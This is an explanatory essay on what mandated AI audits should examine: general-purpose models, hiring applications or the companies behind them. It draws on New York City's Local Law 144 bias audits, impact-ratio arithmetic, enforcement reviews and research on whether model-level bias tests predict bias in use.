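# What mandated AI audits should examine: general-purpose models, deployed applications or the companies behind them

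## What an AI audit can examine: a model, an application or a company

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system or the organisation behind it. The auditor gathers evidence, judges it and reports the result to people with a stake in it. Financial accounting and workplace safety have long relied on similar audits, but AI auditing is much newer. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, date the research field to a 2014 article on auditing algorithms.

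Early AI auditors mostly examined products that did one job, such as sorting job applications or helping to diagnose patients. That changed with general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many different products. An auditor can now examine the model, an application (a product or service that does a particular job, often using another company's model), or the company that trained the model. A good result for any one of them is fairly weak evidence about the other two.

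### The chain behind a hiring tool

Suppose an employer with one vacancy and two thousand applicants buys a screening tool from a software vendor. The tool scores each applicant by comparing their résumé with the job requirements, and the employer's recruiters interview applicants with the highest scores first. To read a résumé, the tool sends it, with instructions the vendor has written, to a general-purpose model that belongs to a third company. The vendor did not train that model, and the third company may never have heard of the employer.

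The value chain runs from the developer (the company that trains the model) through the vendor to the deployer (the organisation that uses the application on real people, here the employer). For example, Greenhouse, a recruiting-software company, lists OpenAI as the provider behind its Talent Matching feature, which compares résumés with criteria that the employer defines and weights. ADP (2026) describes a résumé-matching tool that uses several models, including one from OpenAI.

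Every company in the chain can change who gets an interview. The developer does so by training a new model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as résumé screeners and found that earlier models favoured white applicants, while models from 2024 onwards showed either no gap or a gap in favour of Black applicants. A vendor that moves to a newer model may therefore alter its tool's bias without changing its own code.

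The vendor's choices matter too. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 résumés across fourteen job roles and asked for verdicts in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the models compared two candidates side by side, the order in which the candidates appeared affected the choice. Roy and colleagues conclude that readiness for use depends on the whole configured system, not just the language model. The employer then adds its own criteria and cut-off.

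Faults can also arise from how the parts of a system interact. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, give the example of a résumé parser, the component that extracts facts from the document. It may show no bias when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once the vendor combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and filter. Employers cannot inspect the vendor's algorithms, and vendors see little of how their tools behave at each employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the combined system even if everyone cooperated. They base this on the literature and three legal regimes and did not attempt such an audit, so it is better taken as an untested warning.

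Legal responsibility does not match control very closely either. New York City employers must ensure that an automated hiring tool has been audited for bias before they use it, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), which puts the duty on the company that knows least about the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, however, a US federal court let discrimination claims proceed against a vendor, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reads as a possible extension of liability beyond the employer.

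### Audits, tests and self-assessments

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (probing a system for ways to make it misbehave) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen describes how everyone agrees that auditing is important, then finds that one person meant frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) while another meant classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories).

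A test measures something. If the vendor feeds one résumé to its tool under twenty different names and records the scores, it has run a test. An auditor also has to judge whether the spread among those scores is acceptable, by comparing the evidence with a standard and taking responsibility for a conclusion that other people can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, reserves "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or an organisation and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computation went into training a model. An audit can involve both.

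Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take a stricter definition of an audit from aviation. An aviation auditor comes from outside, follows a traceable process under a recognised standard, and gathers evidence at the level where the fault would occur. To find a fault in how parts work together, for example, the auditor has to test them together. AI auditing mostly falls short of this definition. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 works on auditing whole AI systems, and nearly two-thirds proposed or sketched an approach instead of applying an existing one. They also cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent target the full system.

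In a self-assessment, the company examines itself. It may run the same tests as an outsider would, and its staff can also see the training data and internal records and find problems early enough to fix them. But the company has a conflict of interest, because it wants to release quickly and also decides whether release is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Companies also rarely share the results of internal audits, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives as one reason outsiders put little trust in them. Fortune (2026), in its account of a new institute that promotes outside audits, also objects to AI companies assessing themselves.

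Companies still mostly assess their own AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, including some that allow either.

An audit mandate, a legal duty to have an audit done, has to settle things that a voluntary audit can leave vague:

- **Who faces examination.** In the hiring example this could be the employer, the vendor or the developer, and the company that owes the duty need not be the one that holds the evidence.
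- **Against what standard.** Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed rules, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. Bogen puts New York City's law at the specific end of this range: it produces results that one can compare across companies, and it is poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination.
- **By whom.** An auditor with no ties to the company has more freedom to criticise and usually less access.
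- **How often.** A vendor can change its instructions, or the model beneath them, within days. A yearly audit may describe a tool that no longer exists.
- **Who sees the result.** The board, a regulator, customers and job applicants need different amounts of detail, and some of what an auditor learns is confidential.

Bogen also wants the consequences of a bad result decided before an assessment starts, because companies have sometimes received a worrying finding, called it interesting and carried on.

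### Bias audits and dangerous-capability tests

A bias audit checks whether a system treats groups of people differently, usually by comparing outcomes. It needs a definition of the decision being audited and a population to test. Warden AI's *Greenhouse Talent Matching NYC LL 144 Audit Report* (2026), an outside audit of the Talent Matching feature, counted the labels "Good Match" and "Strong Match" as selection, but not "Partial Match" or "Limited Match". Historical data with enough demographic detail was not available, so Warden AI ran 16,214 samples from its own collection of real résumés through the tool. It then calculated the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If only "Strong Match" counted as selection, the ratios might change even though the software had not. Warden AI cautions that its findings do not predict outcomes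 at any specific employer, which is fair because each employer has its own applicants and criteria. The report does not name the underlying model, and the audit did not need to identify it because it used only inputs and outputs.

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could give serious help with large-scale harm, such as a major cyberattack or the development of a biological weapon, or could carry out the harm itself. The examiner needs only a capable model and a possible misuse, so the test can take place before there is a finished product or an employer using it to assess applicants. Government bodies already test models before release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, such tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation identified safety problems that developers then addressed. Averages matter much less here than in a bias audit,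 because a single determined user may be enough to cause the harm. What that user can obtain also depends on the developer's safeguards in or around the model, which are refusals, filters and account checks.

An audit of an application can't replace an audit of the model it runs on, or vice versa. An auditor who feeds résumés to a hiring tool won't learn whether the model inside it could plan a cyberattack, and testing the model for that ability won't show which applicants get interviews.

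### The three-layer blueprint

In a 2023 paper on large language models, which are general-purpose models that produce text, Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing the model, the application and the company, each in its own way, and sharing findings between the audits.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access the auditor needs | What the other auditors get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit of the developer | Management and quality systems, records of how the developer built the model, who answers for what | Highest: staff, documents, training data | The model's intended and forbidden uses, its known risks |
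| Model audit, before release | Performance, robustness to unexpected input, leakage of training data, truthfulness; also the training data | Middle: the model and its training data, without the company's internal processes | A report on what the model can and cannot do well |
| Application audit, before and after launch | Whether the purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use; effects on people | Lowest: often just inputs, outputs and public documentation | Logs of what happened in use |

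In the hiring example, the governance auditor examines how the developer approves releases and which uses its licence allows. The model auditor tests the model before the vendor builds on it, and might find that it performs poorly on unusual document layouts. The application auditor uses both sets of findings to check whether the developer permits use in hiring and whether the vendor's tool allows for the layout problem. The application auditor also examines how different groups of applicants fare once recruiters rely on the tool's scores. The results for applicants should go back to the developer, which can revise the model and its documentation, and the next governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to receive them.

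Mökander and colleagues say the layers give real assurance only when someone coordinates them, because each auditor depends on facts that another has to establish. Nobody can check a product against a model's intended use if the developer never had to state one. A model auditor can find skewed training data but can say little about unjust discrimination, because what counts as unjust varies with the setting and the jurisdiction. Governance auditors cannot foresee every risk that will emerge in use. In this scheme, malicious use is mainly the governance auditor's responsibility. They check licences and who gets access, while model audits inform limits on dangerous capabilities. This division is now dated, because government institutes test models for misuse directly.

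Mökander and colleagues argue that some risks, such as those from the sourcing of training data, are easier to deal with upstream, at the model level. They therefore see a false dichotomy in the objection that auditors should examine applications, where harm happens, and leave the model alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and holds that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the model beneath its product has also been audited. That seems too strong for bias in hiring, because an auditor can count who gets selected without knowing anything about the model. But the auditor cannot explain a gap between groups from the outside, or judge how long a clean result will last once the developer changes the model.

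The blueprint would require governance and model audits of developers but use application audits more selectively. This is an awkward fit for hiring, because the application is the place to look for discrimination. Mökander and colleagues also leave out governance audits of the companies that build applications, because they think there are too many to audit in practice. They do not settle who should do the auditing, but list candidates ranging from an international agency to private firms paid by the developer. They expect different organisations to audit different layers because each layer requires different skills.

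*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme to systems that produce images, audio and code. It keeps the three layers but drops truthfulness from the examples of what a model auditor should test. Both papers propose designs for audits, and neither tests the coordination in practice.

Lawmakers have tended to start with one target at a time, hiring tools in New York City and frontier developers in Illinois. This leaves open which company in the chain from developer to deployer should have a duty to be audited when control, knowledge and legal responsibility are split between different companies. It also leaves open how far the same auditor registers, independence rules, standards and reports can serve audits of both hiring tools and frontier models.

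## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law has a poor record, even though hiring should suit an audit of the deployed application because the harm happens in one identifiable decision. Most of the trouble comes from how the city defined and enforced the requirement, and a smaller part comes from the decision to audit the application.

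### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, label or make recommendations about job applicants or employees up for promotion. The software's output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. No vendor appears to sell a tool that completely replaces human judgment in hiring, so in practice coverage depends on what "substantially assist" means.

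The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the phrase a narrow meaning. The department enforces the law, and under its rule a tool counts only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment

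Suppose two employers buy the same résumé screener and combine its score with a work test and a phone interview. The first gives the score the most weight, at 40 per cent, and the other two 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the work test 40 per cent and the score and interview 30 per cent each, so it doesn't need one, provided it never lets the score overrule the other two results. Yet the screener may have marked down the same applicants at both firms.

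Each employer decides which description fits, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, also analysed the public comments on the draft rule. Vendors lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted "substantially assist" removed because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt, but the phrase stayed in the rule.

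A covered employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

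The vendor has none of these duties, and the city states in its guidance that vendors are not responsible for the audit. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a significant financial interest in either. The rule sets no professional qualifications for auditors.

### How the auditor calculates an impact ratio

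An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate among the groups being compared. If a tool advances 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women, the selection rates are 30 per cent and 22 per cent. The men's impact ratio is 1.00 and the women's is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73. The auditor does the same for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women, so a full audit of one tool contains 23 ratios.

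The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact that deserves a closer look, but it is not the legal test for discrimination. In the example, four-fifths of the men's rate is 24 per cent, or 72 women, and the tool advanced six fewer.

Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no threshold, so an employer with a ratio of 0.73, or even 0.30, can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination law still applies to the employer, and a published ratio could help someone who sues.

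The same ratio can be strong or weak evidence depending on how many applicants it is based on. In the example above, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 2 per cent of the time if the tool treated men and women alike. If instead 12 of 40 men and 7 of 30 women advanced, the women's ratio would be similar, at 0.78, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. One more successful woman would raise the ratio to 0.89, above the four-fifths line. The minimum calculations the rule requires do not include how likely a gap is to occur by chance.

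Very small groups cause a further problem, because every group's rate is divided by the highest rate, and one person's score can sharply change a small group's rate. A worked example in the department's rule has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, giving the group a rate of 75 per cent, which ties for the highest in the table. If one of those three had scored below the median, the rate would have been 50 per cent. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but these four men make up 2.4 per cent. In larger samples, the same groups can be left out under this exclusion. *Null Compliance* found that published reports omitted 20 per cent of ratios on this ground, mostly for Indigenous groups.

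The auditor has to report how many applicants did not state their sex or race but leaves them out of the ratios. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. To work out how much the omitted applicants could matter, they assigned all of them to one group and calculated the lowest and highest rates that group could have had.

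If the example of 400 men and 300 women also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, the reported ratio would still be 0.73, but the true ratio could be lower or higher. If all 50 were women who did not advance, the women's selection rate would be 66 out of 350, or 19 per cent, and their ratio would be 0.63. If all 50 were women who advanced, the rate would be 116 out of 350, or 33 per cent, and the ratio would be 1.10.

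These are extreme assumptions, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. But 83 per cent of the audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and several lacked it for most. Where auditors disclosed how many applicants were missing data, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumptions. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in sex and race, the share was still 28 per cent.

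Tools that give scores need a different calculation because nobody has been selected yet. The auditor finds the median score and counts everyone above it as selected, but employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit ratio would be 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 70 people, and those are 50 men and 20 women, then 12.5 per cent of the men and 6.7 per cent of the women get an interview. The ratio for interviews is 0.53, which the required audit would not show.

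### What the audit leaves out

The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that rejects older applicants or people with disabilities can have excellent ratios.

A tool that does not work can also do well in the audit, because auditors don't have to check whether people with high scores do the job better than people with low ones. A tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 for every large group. The rule lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used made-up scores from a random-number function. In another case, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Employers and applicants could probably learn little from either kind of audit.

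The law leaves much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses Local Law 144 as its case study of unsettled questions in AI auditing, including how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors even interpreted the ratio differently. The rule's formula cannot give a figure above 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection contained a higher figure, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

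### Whose applicants the audit describes

The employer is responsible for the audit, but the vendor often arranges it. In one of the department's examples, an employer asks its vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor data it has gathered from several customers. Pooling data this way is useful because a firm that hires thirty people a year can't produce meaningful ratios from its own records.

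An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum share that the employer must contribute. The invented figures below show what can happen when a small employer pools its data with a large one's.

| Data used | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
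| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both, pooled | 540 of 1,100 (49%) | 520 of 1,100 (47%) | 0.96 |

The small employer can post an impact ratio of 0.96 on its website even if women there advance at half the rate of men. This could happen if it set a higher cut-off, weighted the criteria differently or attracted different applicants.

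Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer has 800 male and 200 female applicants and advances half of each group, while another has 200 men and 800 women and advances a tenth of each. Both have a ratio of 1.00, but in the pooled data 42 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women advance, for a ratio of 0.43. A pooled result is a reasonable guide for an employer that uses the tool much as the others do, on similar applicants. For any other employer it may be of very little use, and a reader of the published summary usually cannot tell which case applies.

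Gerchick and colleagues repeatedly found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results in audit reports that different employers had posted as their own. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to draw on the same underlying analyses. Audits that pooled data from several employers would be an innocent explanation, but it was unclear from the reports whether that was the reason.

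Such an audit examines the vendor's product as a group of customers used it. It does not isolate any one employer's hiring or look at how the vendor built or tested the product. The rule also does not require anyone to name any general-purpose model that the product is built on.

### Whether a vendor can be liable

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruiting software, in 2023. The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, may extend liability from employers to vendors. Mobley claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

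In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) lists disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law among the allegations. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of all fifty states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

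The refusal to dismiss Mobley's case shows that a vendor cannot count on ending such a lawsuit early. It does not establish that Workday's software discriminated, or that vendors in general are liable for their customers' hiring. A win for Mobley would make a vendor liable for discrimination and give vendors a strong reason to want audits, but it would not require them to commission any. An audit that met only New York's minimum standard would be of limited help in a case like this, because it would cover race but not age or disability.

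### How many employers published audits

*Null Compliance* reports a study in which 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and the researchers checked their findings. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in warehouses or shops.

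An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, have decided that the tool's score carries too little weight for the law to apply, or have sent its notices by email. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, which the researchers call "null compliance". The study therefore does not show that the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit broke the law. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One company uses such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it didn't need one.

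The published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones. In the reports the Cornell study analysed, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors told the *Auditing Work* researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the Cornell study began. There could be other reasons for each case, but the law gives employers a motive to hide bad results, because fines for a single tool are at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination suit can cost far more.

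Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger, later collection of audits and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio under 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding because they counted audits instead of individual ratios, and a single low ratio is not unusual in an audit with up to 23 of them. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. They also found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

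The interviews in *Auditing Work* help explain why even a willing employer can struggle with an audit. Vendors held the data and were often reluctant to release it, and confidentiality agreements made it harder to obtain. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" on the client's behalf. The auditor also said the guidance contains almost nothing about sampling, so someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with excellent results. Some auditors inferred race and sex from applicants' names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

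Most of those interviewed liked the law's aims and thought it did not work very well. One called it "the first pancake".

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the system ineffective, as the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relies on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested what happened to them by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits,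 and all of the silent duplicates that Gerchick and colleagues found were in its reports.)

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review therefore provided no information about the much larger number of employers that had posted no audit.

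In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner had already told the City Council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. She also said that it had received few complaints, but that is weak evidence of compliance, given what happened to the test calls and how hard it is for applicants to know that a tool has scored them.

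The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, stronger reviews of audits and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints are so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified. *Null Compliance* had interpreted the law to mean that the department could not investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department can enforce the law proactively but rarely does, so its refusal seems to reflect a choice about resources more than a legal limit.

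In July 2026, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still listed the 2023 rule with no amendment. The City Council has instead ordered more research through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. Illinois has acted more directly. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice to those affected (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

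### Which failures come from auditing the application

The city's experience could be read as a case against auditing applications at all. One way to test that reading is to ask which of the problems would have remained if the law had required audits of general-purpose models or companies instead.

Changing what auditors examine would probably not fix the problem of missing audits. Audits are missing because companies decide privately whether the law covers them, and because there is no central register that outsiders can check. A law on general-purpose models with the same gaps would leave outsiders just as unsure. The city could instead fix this by covering any tool that scores applicants and requiring employers to file a declaration when they consider themselves exempt. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit before they start using a tool.

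The audits also have no pass mark, cover only a short list of protected groups and don't check whether the tool works because of how the law was drafted. An auditor of hiring software could test for age bias, where the data exist, or compare scores with later job performance. Lost complaints and superficial reviews are enforcement problems that would undermine audits of models, applications or companies.

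The struggle over vendors' data has a different cause. The city put the duty on the company that uses the tool, which neither built it nor controls the records. It did so because a city can regulate employers within its borders, while most vendors are elsewhere. As a result, the auditor depends on the goodwill of a vendor that has no duty under the law, and an employer that gets a bad result has to persuade the vendor to change the product. The fault lies in who carries the duty, so the application could remain the audit target while the vendor took on part of the work. The European Union has written duties for the makers of hiring tools as well as for employers.

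Two weaknesses do come from the choice to audit the hiring tool. First, an audit based only on the tool's inputs and outputs cannot explain a gap between groups or show how long a result will last. Testing the underlying model might help, if bias measured there carries over to the finished tool. Second, a single tool is only one part of hiring. Recruiters read the scores and sometimes ignore them, other software filters applicants before or after, and some people get the job through a friend. Gerchick and colleagues therefore regard audits of isolated tools as incomplete.

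Shifting the whole duty to the vendor would make the first of these weaknesses easier to address but make the second worse. The vendor can give auditors access to its software and explain a change of model, but it may not know what cut-off each customer uses or whom the recruiters went on to interview. Without those records, an auditor could again publish only a pooled ratio.

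## Experiments that test the model itself for bias

If many hiring tools run on one general-purpose model, auditing that model once would be much cheaper than auditing every tool. The auditor could use far more test cases than most employers have applicants, and would not need any vendor's records. But the model audit can replace audits of the tools only if a model that shows little bias in the laboratory also shows little bias in the products that other companies build on it. The evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't, although model tests reveal some things that New York's audits miss.

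Researchers first looked for such a link in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reported in 2020 that bias in embeddings did not correlate with bias in the programs that used them. Other teams then compared language models before and after fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) reports that six studies from 2020 to 2023, one covering 19 models, largely found that measuring bias at the earlier stage was of little use for judging bias at the later one.

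### The RUTEd study

Lum and colleagues then ran their own test on newer models. They compared a standard bias test, the kind they call a "trick test", with three tasks closer to what people ask of a chatbot. They call tasks like these RUTEd evaluations, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

In the short test, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "carpenter is", and recorded how likely the next word was to be one of eleven male words, such as "he" or "boy", or one of eleven female words. They repeated this for 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

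For the realistic tasks, the model wrote three kinds of text about each occupation:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, say, a carpenter
- a persona, which is a sketch of an imaginary customer that product designers use
- a simple paragraph for someone learning English

Each model wrote 30 or 64 versions of every text. The researchers counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female.

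They scored both kinds of test in three ways. The first two scores use the male share minus the female share for each occupation. *Skew* is the average of these differences and shows whether the model leans towards men or women overall. *Neutrality* is the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction. The third score, *stereotype*, is the average of the stereotypical share minus the unstereotypical share.

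Even within one test, the choice of formula can decide whether a model looks fair. Suppose a model makes carpenters male 80 per cent of the time and nurses male 10 per cent of the time. The male share minus the female share is 0.6 for carpenters and −0.8 for nurses. Skew is then −0.1, which looks close to balanced, while neutrality and stereotype are both 0.7.

The study covered nine models: three sizes of Llama-2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. The researchers could run the short test only on the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM models, because it needs next-word probabilities that they could not get for the other two. The table shows how closely the short test's ranking of those seven models matched the ranking from each realistic task. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship.

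| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Results on one realistic task did not predict results on another either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises.

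Lum and colleagues also examined how well the short test works for choosing a model. Among the three sizes of Llama-2, it rated the middle one least biased. That model was least biased in three of the nine realistic results, as expected from a random choice. Among all seven models, the short test never identified the least biased one in nine attempts. Chance would give one or two successes, so this doesn't prove that the test misleads, but it gives no reason to trust it.

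The study tested only seven models, so it could easily miss a moderate relationship. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before statisticians would usually call it significant. Some of the values in the table are above 0.5, and a larger study might confirm them. The models are also old now, and the study looked only at gender and occupation. The scoring is odd too, because it counted the most negative skew as the least biased, which would reward a model that wrote almost exclusively about women.

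The conclusion held up in some checks. When Lum and colleagues reworded the short test in ten ways and the realistic tasks in thirty for the Llama-2 models, the correlations stayed low. Rewording changed the results of the short test more than those of the realistic tasks. An earlier version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), included a second kind of short test, in which the model had to say whether "he" or "she" in a sentence referred to a physician or a secretary. The results of that test did not correspond to those of the realistic tasks either.

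### What a fairness certificate would be worth

Suppose a regulator ranks models with a short test and certifies the less biased half. If the test predicted bias in use perfectly, every certified model would also be in the less biased half in use. If test scores had no correlation with bias in use, only half of the certified models would be, the same as if the regulator had chosen at random. With the average correlation of 0.12 from the RUTEd study, the share would be about 54 per cent, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

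A low correlation concerns how the models rank against each other, so it does not show that a certified model is badly biased. Every model on the market might be only slightly biased in a given use. But the certificate would not be evidence of that, and it could do harm if a vendor or employer accepted it instead of testing the product.

The regulator would also have to pick a test. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked a set of models with several widely used methods and got different rankings. A developer whose model failed under one method could reasonably point to another under which it passed.

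A more realistic test would be an improvement, but the near-zero correlations among the results for stories, personas and English exercises suggest that its findings would apply only to the use it imitates. The regulator might end up with a separate certificate for each use, such as hiring or tutoring.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair at all

Some of the same researchers argue that a general certificate is impossible in principle. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a large language model could satisfy formal definitions of fairness developed for single-purpose software. Some steps in their argument are much stronger than others.

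Under one definition of fairness, called *unawareness*, a system is fair if it never receives information about group membership. A bank can delete the "gender" column from a table of loan applicants, but nobody can remove gender, age and nationality from the text that trains a language model, because they appear throughout it. Deleting "Portugal" from a story about a woman who grew up there may make the story incoherent, and a model can often infer personal characteristics from what remains.

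This seems right for any model that learns from ordinary writing, and better methods are unlikely to change it. It matters less than it first appears, because a model that can infer an applicant's gender may not use it in a decision. Anthis and colleagues add that outsiders can't verify unawareness because developers publish so little about their training data. That obstacle results from developers' choices, and a law could remove it by requiring disclosure.

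The next step concerns *group fairness*, which requires some statistic to be equal across groups. It might be the selection rate, as in New York's audits, or the rate of mistakes. Anthis and colleagues cite a formal result by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might meet. (A trivial model, such as one that rejects everybody, can manage it.)

The same tool can have different impact ratios when different people apply. Suppose a tool selects every applicant with a forklift licence. In one city, 40 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants have the licence, so the impact ratio is 1.00. In another city, the figures are 50 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women, so the ratio is 0.40. If the job requires the licence, the tool makes no mistakes about either group in the second city, so it passes a test of equal error rates but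 fails a test of equal selection rates. Earlier proofs, which Anthis and colleagues also cite, show that several such definitions of fairness generally cannot all be met at once in real conditions.

These results are mathematical, so no advance in AI will overturn them. But they only rule out a guarantee that holds for every population, and most regulators need less than that. An auditor can still test a tool on the applicants of one city. A general-purpose model is harder to test this way because nobody can name the population in advance.

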